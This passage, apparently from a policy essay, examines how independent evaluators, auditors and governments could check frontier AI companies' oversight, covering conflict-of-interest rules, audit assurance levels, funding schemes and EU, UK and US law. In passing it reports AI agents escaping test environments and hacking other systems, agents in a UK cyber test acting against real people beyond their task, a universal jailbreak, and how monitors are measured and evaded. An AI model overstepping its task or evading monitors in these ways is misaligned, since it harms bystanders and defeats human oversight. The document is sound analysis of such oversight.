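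Andy would still have broken the rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts. But people easily persuade themselves that their own conflicts are irrelevant, so specific questions help.

Gyges makes a related point about social ties. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if its staff had to meet that standard. Withdrawing the whole organisation seems excessive if only some staff have such ties, but a rule removing those individuals from the work would be reasonable. A form can easily cover siblings, partners and housemates. Friendship is harder to define, and any definition strict enough to matter could exclude much of the field.

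AEF-1 has a larger gap on donors. Bak-Coleman objects that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with a large holding in Anthropic could pay most of the costs of an organisation that assesses Anthropic, and readers of the assessment might never know.

Evaluators protect their independence mainly by refusing company money, as METR does. Transluce is also a nonprofit and publishes an independence and transparency policy. These policies are valuable because they remove the most direct form of pressure, but they also make evaluators more dependent on donors. Some of the people who could and would fund AI evaluation made their money in technology or have invested in AI. An evaluator could disclose its donors and their stakes immediately, but finding enough donors without such stakes would take much longer unless someone sets up a shared fund.

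### Questions for a revised checklist

AEF-1's owners could close most of these gaps by rewriting the checklist. The 48-month figure below comes from *PNAS*, and the 5% and 10% thresholds are only illustrations.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Has anyone on the evaluation worked or consulted for the company or a direct competitor in the past 48 months? | Disclose; no final say on the findings if the work was on the same system |
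| Has anyone discussed a job with either of them since work on the evaluation began? | That person leaves the evaluation |
| Does any AI developer own part of the evaluator or hold a seat on its board? | Disclose the size of the stake; the evaluator does not count as independent above 10% or with a board seat |
| Does a close relative, partner or housemate of anyone on the evaluation work for the company or own shares in it? | That person leaves the evaluation |
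| Does any donor who provides more than 5% of the evaluator's income hold a stake in an AI developer? | Disclose the donor and the stake |

Under these rules, METR would have had to take one person off its Anthropic assessment, and the Frontier Risk Report would have had to mention Cunningham's past job. If Hewitt's consulting fell within the 48 months, he could still have worked on the Transluce report, but without a final say. Goodfire's position would depend on the size of Anthropic's stake and the rights attached to it. None of this would have stopped an evaluation, so the burden looks modest.

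The answers would still come from the evaluators themselves. A donor might also refuse to reveal its investments, and the evaluator should then at least have to report the refusal.

### The hope of future access

No extra question would help with the worry that evaluators want to be invited back. If asked whether they hope to keep a company's cooperation, all evaluators that need it would say yes, and readers would learn nothing about which findings that hope had affected.

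METR acknowledged this pressure in its Frontier Risk Report, but it has also criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

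This is good evidence that one company can tolerate criticism from one evaluator, but weaker evidence about the field, because METR is unusually well known and journalists would notice if Anthropic dropped it. A company might just stop answering a small evaluator's emails. Outsiders also can't count the criticisms that evaluators considered and left out.

The open letter's condition on retaliation would help with lawsuits and funding, but it does not explicitly guarantee continued access. Companies and evaluators could agree on fixed terms. Under a two-year agreement that the company cannot end early, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report in month 3 keeps its access for another 21 months, but one that publishes in month 23 has one month left and a renewal to negotiate. Longer terms would make renewals less frequent, but the company would still decide whether to renew.

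Medical rules offer little guidance on access to companies, because a guideline panel can work largely from published trials. It can criticise a drug without needing the manufacturer's permission to meet again. An evaluator of AI oversight needs access to the company's logs, internal models and staff, and will need it again for the next assessment. AEF-1 can require an evaluator to disclose who controls that access, but it cannot require a company to grant it.

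## The case for an audit profession with accreditation and shared funding

Even under AEF-1, a company can choose its own evaluator and pay for the work. Supporters of an audit profession want to change this by making today's voluntary evaluators more like financial auditors or product-safety laboratories, with published standards, credentials they can lose, and fees that don't come directly from the company they examine.

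Product safety is an encouraging precedent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection organisations back to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV organisations now inspect cars and medical devices too. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to create an equivalent before their first disaster.

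The most detailed plan for such a profession comes from Brundage and colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, had founded a nonprofit institute that calls for independent audits. His co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might expect to do some of the auditing, so they aren't neutral about whether more auditing is needed.

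### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues say a frontier AI audit has to both verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards, using deep, secure access to non-public information. A company that truthfully says it monitors 60% of its agents would pass the verification but fail any sensible standard.

The plan has eight principles. Audits should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Auditors should examine the whole company, state how much confidence their findings support, and use deep access without leaking secrets. They should be independent experts who follow a rigorous process, keep their conclusions up to date and report them clearly.

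The principle of assessing the whole company matters most for oversight, because an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the company. For example, an auditor might test the monitor on a well-known coding agent and never learn about a research agent with wider permissions. Engineers might loosen the monitor's threshold after the test. Two agents that each look harmless might do damage together. Or the company might protect its public product carefully but leave the servers that store its models exposed.

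Brundage and colleagues propose keeping conclusions up to date with certificates that lapse when their assumptions stop being true. A certificate for monitoring coverage could list the company's agent platforms and the version of the monitor. If a department then introduced a new platform, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had checked it.

### The four assurance levels

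Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Evidence | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Testing access to versions of one system, including its chain of thought; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, company statements, interviews with key staff | Glaring faults |
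| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use | Repeats of company tests, interviews across teams, checks that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Continuous monitoring and a full account of computing use | Most concealment |
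| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several separate teams, with inspections at short notice | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, unless the method is completely new |

An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's monitoring is terrible, so a high assurance level does not mean that the company is safe.

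Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's autumn assessment of research at Anthropic probably falls between the two lower levels. It used internal data and staff interviews, which go beyond what AAL-1 requires, but it examined a single question and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

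### One claim at each level

Suppose a company says, "our monitors see nearly all internal agent activity", and explains that it means 99.9% of agent runs.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the company's description of its monitoring, ask engineers how they count runs, and start a few runs to see whether they show up in the monitor's logs. The auditor could then write, "For the coding agent we examined, we found nothing that contradicts the company's figure." The auditor would have to take the company's list of agents largely on trust.

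At AAL-2, the auditor would choose some teams, draw a random sample of runs from their records and check that the monitor received each one. The size of the sample limits what the auditor can say. If the monitor received all of them, then with 95% confidence:

share of unmonitored runs < 3 ÷ number of runs sampled (approximately)

A clean sample of 300 runs therefore supports a claim of 99% coverage, but a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000 clean runs. With the larger sample, the auditor could write, "In the teams we examined, monitors received at least 99.9% of the agent runs in the company's records from March to June." The claim has to be limited to the company's records because a run on an engineer's local setup that kept no records could never appear in the sample.

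The auditor can check what happened in March only if the company kept proper logs at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Setting up logging in advance takes little effort, but missing records often can't be reconstructed later.

At AAL-3, the auditor could start from the company's chips instead of its list of agents, adding up the computing power used on all of them and subtracting what the known training runs, products and agents needed. If the company has 100,000 chips and the auditor can account for 99.5% of their use, the remainder equals the use of 500 chips. The auditor could then write: "Monitors received at least 99.9% of known agent runs this year, and any unknown deployment on these chips used no more computing than 500 of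 them supply." That is a much stronger statement, although 500 chips could still run a lot of agents. It also holds only if nobody has tampered with the measuring equipment.

An AAL-4 auditor would not make that assumption. It would use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections to support a claim such as "Monitors received all agent activity above the agreed size, even allowing for attempts to hide some of it." Nobody could carry out such an audit when Brundage and colleagues wrote their plan.

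Even the AAL-4 sentence is only about coverage. An audit of oversight should also give conclusions on detection and staff response, and state the level of assurance for each. A company could easily reach AAL-2 on coverage while its detection rate is based on a few weeks of testing.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The choice of auditor can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company's monitoring is poor, and any one auditor has a 30% chance of missing this and passing it. A company that can hire three auditors in turn and publish only the best report has a much higher chance of a pass, if their mistakes are independent:

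chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If somebody else assigns a single auditor, the chance stays at 30%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from companies that opt in would finance the system. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. It therefore recommends that private auditors do the examinations and that the government oversee the auditors.

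Koivula and Tlaie suggest a pooled fund that AI companies could set up themselves. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. That would be $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. Even the smaller sum would cover several AAL-2 audits if the estimate of $1 million or more per audit is about right. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would also need a protected channel for reporting interference.

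Fathom, a nonprofit that develops AI policy, favours independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state or federal government sets safety goals and authorises these expert organisations to work out how to measure them. Companies can then seek a certificate from an IVO, and a government might give certified companies some protection from lawsuits.

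| | Clearinghouse | Pooled fund | IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The clearinghouse | The fund | The company, from an authorised list |
| Who pays | Companies that opt in, through fees | AI companies and possibly donors, through the fund | Presumably the company |
| Who accredits | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | The fund sets entry criteria; recognised accreditation bodies take over later | State or federal government |
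| Who removes | Presumably the clearinghouse | Presumably the fund, which would also rotate assessors | The government, by withdrawing the licence |

The clearinghouse and the fund would both stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. IVOs would largely leave that problem unsolved, because a company could still look for the most lenient licensed organisation. Legal protection would make an easily obtained certificate more valuable. A strict licensing authority could limit the damage, but it would have to identify which organisations were too lenient.

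Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* partly accepts this, saying that competition between verifiers suits voluntary certification better than the mandatory checks it wants for catastrophic risks. It also criticises OpenAI's proposal because the proposal lets developers hire their own auditor, and contrasts this with Anthropic's call for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

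So far IVOs have made modest progress in law. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only ordered a study of IVOs, including whether a licensing scheme would be feasible, though Fathom also counts Virginia as a state that has advanced the idea.

The fund's supporters should take seriously the knowledge lost when assessors rotate. A team that has spent two years with a company knows where the company's unusual agents run and which logs are unreliable, and a new team has to learn this from scratch. Rotating the lead auditor while keeping some specialists might be a reasonable compromise.

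Insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues say an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit more than a flattering one. But Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks may be systemic and global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence about which works. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

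All these arrangements still require the company to give the auditor access. Companies that join a clearinghouse or fund would have to commit to giving access to whichever auditor it assigns. Otherwise, a company could pay its share and turn away any auditor it disliked.

### The industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

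By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks. OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

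By late September the plan was more definite. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies had a tentative name for the body and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

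They had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, the comparison with FINRA is much weaker. FINRA operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission and can fine its members or expel them from the business. A body without government oversight would have to rely on its members' consent.

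The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a closer model for auditors. Congress created it after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its board would have significant representation from outside both the AI and audit industries. If the three developers controlled the Standards Authority, the companies under audit would decide who was fit to audit them.

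Brundage and colleagues draw a related warning from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they attribute partly to excessive self-certification. An industry body could still do useful work on technical formats. For example, developers could already agree on how to count an agent run, which would benefit everyone else.

### Capture and competition on price

Financial auditing is the most informative precedent for an AI audit profession, and its record is mixed. Outside auditors can examine very sensitive information without routinely leaking it. But Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and Koivula and Tlaie write that the firm ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues add that the profession has struggled with conflicts of interest even after the reforms that followed.

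Audit rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. This safeguard would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are very few frontier developers, and an auditor would need at least seven clients to stay under the 15% limit and at least ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other work. The second option favours large professional firms, which are also the most likely to have other business with developers, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

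Price competition is a separate danger. An AAL-1 audit might cost $400,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million. If customers see only the word "audited", a company can save $600,000 by buying the weaker one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them with poor work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both write for firms that could gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, though the problem they describe is real. Printing the assurance level on every certificate would help, provided customers learn what it means.

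Capture can also happen without fees. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who says that Anthropic has "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". He says several safety groups privately agreed with a statement against Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. His evidence is private conversations, so nobody else can check it. If he is right, a pooled fund would remove only part of the pressure, because an auditor might still want to stay on good terms with a company's staff and its donors.

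Even an independent audit may accomplish less than the public expects. People tend to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Bogen also told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants mandatory fixes, clear responsibilities, and a way to notify the relevant outsiders when a company fails a check.

### Whether the methods are ready

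Unlike financial auditors, who check accounts against shared accounting principles, AI auditors often have to invent the test first. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury says that in every engagement she helps clients define what "good" means. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, calls the field "still the Wild West" because nothing specifies how much testing is enough. Brown still says he would build accreditation before any other infrastructure, because clients can't tell which auditors are competent.

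Premature accreditation could give weak methods official approval, but some kinds of oversight work are more mature than others. Comparing a list of agent runs with a monitor's logs is close to what auditors already do with invoices and payments. Estimating how often a monitor would catch a clever agent is still research, as the disagreements between published tests show. An accreditation body could start with coverage, record-keeping and independence, and add detection estimates later.

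An audit profession could also test whether a method is ready for certification. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions. If one accredited team reports that a monitor catches 90% of attacks and another reports 60% for the same monitor, neither figure should appear on a certificate yet.

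### Whether there are enough auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. Demand for this work is rising quickly. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) observed that Illinois had required audits by "a profession that does not exist". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed under the White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

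By a rough calculation, a few hundred people might be enough for the lower levels. If an AAL-2 audit takes ten people six months, two audits a year at each of six developers would use 60 person-years, or a fifth of a workforce of 300. But if AAL-3 required 30 people at each developer all year, it would take 180 people, or 60% of that workforce. Many people in the field already have other work, and more than 100 of them are technical staff at the UK institute. Brundage and colleagues also think that broad coverage is achievable at the lower levels but not immediately at the highest.

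Brundage and colleagues want to train academic researchers, including graduate students, and to let people without accreditation do limited technical work under a lead auditor. The workforce could then grow fairly quickly, but strict independence rules would shrink it again, because many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them. Recent employees of the company could join as subcontractors with a narrow task.

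## The case for public authorities setting and checking the standard

An accredited auditor with independent funding still cannot examine a company that refuses to let it in. A government can require access by law, which is the main reason some people want public authorities to set the standard for AI oversight and check that companies meet it. For example, a government could require every developer to hand over its monitoring logs and fine those that don't.

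A law would also cover companies that stay out of voluntary schemes, and those companies are likely to have the weakest oversight. Suppose six of ten developers each stop 80% of their agents' harmful runs and the other four each stop 40%. If only the six agree to an assessment, the published average is 80%, but the average for all ten is 64%.

The remaining argument is that somebody has to decide how many missed problems are acceptable, and public authorities can be held accountable for the choice. A donor-funded evaluator can inform that decision but has no mandate to make it. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, but they have no say over a company's board.

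### Voluntary testing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' AI models but has no legal power to make a company share one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and count similar bodies in ten other countries. AISI has also tested oversight itself, and its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 post on what its staff learned from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

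The limits of this arrangement became clear in April, when the institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify the final configuration, and OpenAI was not obliged to act on the findings. METR had described a similar problem with GPT-4, whose final version it never received.

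In September, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

In the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. Several of these affect the measurement of oversight directly:

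- no statutory power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- weak controls on AI that companies use internally
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment

Incident reporting may matter more than it appears to, because reports of real incidents that a monitor missed are one of the few ways to find out whether the staged cases used to measure its detection rate were too easy.

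A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee notes, American and Chinese firms build most of the advanced models outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. Some companies would comply, but others might launch late or not at all.

UK AISI's plan, published on 12 October, follows the prime minister's September commitment to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. It sets out the technical practices and controls that UK AISI considers most urgent, particularly for risks that now appear during development, before release. UK AISI doesn't ask for legal powers. It wants to work out these practices and controls with developers and others, and the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards.

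This is a reasonable division of labour. Companies may show more of their monitoring to a research partner than to a regulator, and a practice that several developers have used for a year gives lawmakers something concrete to copy. Until the practice becomes law, though, developers can ignore the parts they find inconvenient.

### What the EU requires

The EU already has many of the powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". These rules took effect for new models in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

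Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

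A Code of Practice describes one way to comply with a binding law, and developers can choose another. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signatories must give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including those with minimal safety restrictions. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement. Signatories must also publish how they select evaluators, and they may not train models on evaluators' work without consent.

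Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. Their disclosure policies must allow publication within 30 business days unless a serious risk justifies a longer delay. This is a clear improvement on agreements that let a company request a delay with no published limit.

These duties come under monitoring after release and concern access to the model. An evaluator could use that access to find out how easily a monitor catches the model misbehaving, but not whether the developer's staff read their alerts. The AI Office could ask about that, and signatories must give it their unredacted safety frameworks. The public may get only a high-level summary.

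The AI Office is also working out who counts as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a workshop in July at which experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they are testing for, skill in evaluation, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and management independence. The report, published on 21 October, gives the office's current views, which may change.

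The Commission's test of "influence" is broader than AEF-1's test of whether the developer exercised organisational or financial control. Accenture might be able to show that Anthropic does not control Accenture's work for it, but would find it harder to show that Anthropic has no influence, since Anthropic pays for the work and Accenture uses Anthropic's coding agent heavily. However, the Commission's description mentions only the developer under evaluation, so, like AEF-1, it seems to overlook evaluators that a competitor partly owns.

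How the office combines scores will matter too. Suppose it rates evaluators from 0 to 10 on qualification and on independence, then adds the two scores. A brilliant team that depends on the developer for its income might get 9 and 3, while a competent, independent team might get 6 and 6. Both total 12, although the first team is a poor choice to check the company that pays it. A minimum score on each criterion would solve this.

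| EU measure | Status | What it asks of an evaluator | What it gives an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Qualified and independent, if appointed by the AI Office | A public authority that can demand access |
| Code of Practice | Optional way to comply | Keep the model running, protect sensitive data, avoid endangering the public, follow disclosure rules and not use findings as a threat | Free access, protection from retaliation and a limit on most publication delays |
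| AI Office scoring system | In development | Relevant expertise, evaluation skills and freedom from the developer's influence | Possibly a recognised score |
| Standards taskforce | Proposed in 2024 | Sound tests that others can repeat and run | A shared, regularly updated method |

The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act, the strongest law on AI evaluation, might not cover some of the internal activity that METR examined for rogue deployments.

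### Who would keep the tests up to date

A score for evaluators would not show whether their tests are good. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed that a group of vetted independent researchers write and update standards for the tests. They set four criteria, which an example helps explain. An evaluator stages 50 attacks, and a monitor catches 45 of them, or 90%.

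The result has internal validity if it is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. It would lack internal validity if, for example, the monitor caught only 30 of the attacks after the evaluator reworded them, because that would mean the original wording had inflated the score. The result has external validity if it holds outside the test. It is reproducible if a second team with the same recordings, code and settings also gets about 90%. A test is portable if the AI Office can easily run it on its own computers and apply it to another company's monitor.

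Portability is particularly useful to a public authority that wants to apply one rule to everyone. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) free testing software, helps with this, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Governments also share guidance through an international network, which completed its first best-practice document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

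Paskov and colleagues warn that fixed standards could do harm in a field that changes this quickly. They suggest placing the taskforce in either the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, whose legal duties already include developing evaluation methods, or its advisory forum, where the European standards body CEN has a permanent seat. The panel seems better suited to a document that needs frequent revision, because methods for testing monitors are still closer to research than to industrial standards. The forum would offer an easier route to an international standard later.

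### State laws in the US

American states have mostly started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

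| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Similar duties |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar duties |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Disclosure gives outsiders a claim to check. If a framework says that staff review severe alerts within 30 minutes, an employee who knows it usually takes two days can report the discrepancy, and California's law protects whistleblowers. But nobody is required to check whether such claims are true. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere, so other governments could follow its handling of these claims.

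An annual audit would provide the missing check, but its value depends on the standard the auditor applies. Transformer reported in April that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, had endorsed an earlier Illinois bill under which auditors would verify that companies followed their own safety policies. Under that approach, a company can pass by promising very little. A developer that promises to review severe alerts within 30 minutes and does so for 95% of them has broken its policy, while one that promises "timely" review and takes three days has probably followed its own. If all companies had to meet a common minimum, such as a maximum review time for severe alerts, vague promises would no longer make the audit easier to pass.

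Penalties also differ. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. A large developer could treat the New York fine as a minor expense, although it might still want to avoid the publicity.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

There is much less agreement on what the federal government should do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) compares ideas from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. Some would require audits of AI in particular uses, such as hiring. Others would create a single testing body, place evaluators inside companies, or have outside organisations certify models. The most demanding would have a government body assess and approve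 AI systems before release.

These proposals need very different amounts of public authority. A certification scheme can work with a small office that licenses the certifiers. Approval before release needs government staff who can judge the evidence themselves, and do so quickly enough not to delay a safe model for months.

For now, the Trump administration prefers agreements with companies. On 29 September the president and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord covers internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and allows for later legislation. It is voluntary, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech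 Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically, as instructions to companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The accord does have some useful terms. It includes audits and an independent board committee that is supposed to oversee both the findings and the company's response (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This addresses the common problem of audits that nobody acts on.

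Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both announce that they had kept the commitment, even if one commissioned a three-month study of its monitoring logs by specialists and the other a two-week review of policy documents by the firm that designed its monitor.

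She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. Reports would have to state their scope, their limits and any significant findings. She also wants the rules to be affordable for smaller developers.

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from such rules. This matters more for her remedies than for her criticism, which anyone can check by looking for a definition of independence in the accord. Minimum qualifications based on existing credentials would favour established assurance firms, while a requirement to have tested AI monitors under attack would favour groups like METR. A public authority would have to choose between these requirements or, better, require both kinds of experience on the same team.

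### Political pressure

A public tester can be independent of companies but not of politicians. The White House's request about British access is the clearest example, because the politicians who interrupted the testing were foreign. A legal right of access would have helped UK AISI argue with the companies, but the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, also had trouble over its leadership. Transformer cites a report that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director and then changed its mind while he was joining. Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, reportedly got the job. The episode shows how easily a department can change the leadership of a body inside it, though the account doesn't establish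 that the change was improper, and it may even have spared the centre a conflict of interest.

Fixed terms for directors and a legal duty to publish results would reduce this risk. Using several testers would also help, because a government that blocks its own institute's report could not as easily block one from METR or the EU.

### Staff and security

Government bodies have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay more. UK AISI has recruited well despite paying less, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset, and suggest it could help private firms do more of the testing.

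The UK AI Security Institute's most serious problem of 2026 came from its own testing. In August it disclosed that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Several teams worked on tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and safer test designs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute could resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October.

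The episode weakens the idea that a public body can automatically be trusted to test safely. An evaluator that runs dangerous agents needs good oversight of its own, so a public standard should apply to government testers as well as companies. The episode also shows the risk of relying on a single tester, since one incident can stop the most important tests for weeks. To its credit, the institute published the incident and examined what had gone wrong. A company that depends on customers' confidence would have had more reason to keep quiet.

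### Slow rules

Legislation moves much more slowly than AI. The EU could not enforce its rules until a year after they took effect. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028, at least 17 months later. Yet the single step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra greatly increased how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. A law that had named reading the model's reasoning as the approved way to monitor agents would already look dated.

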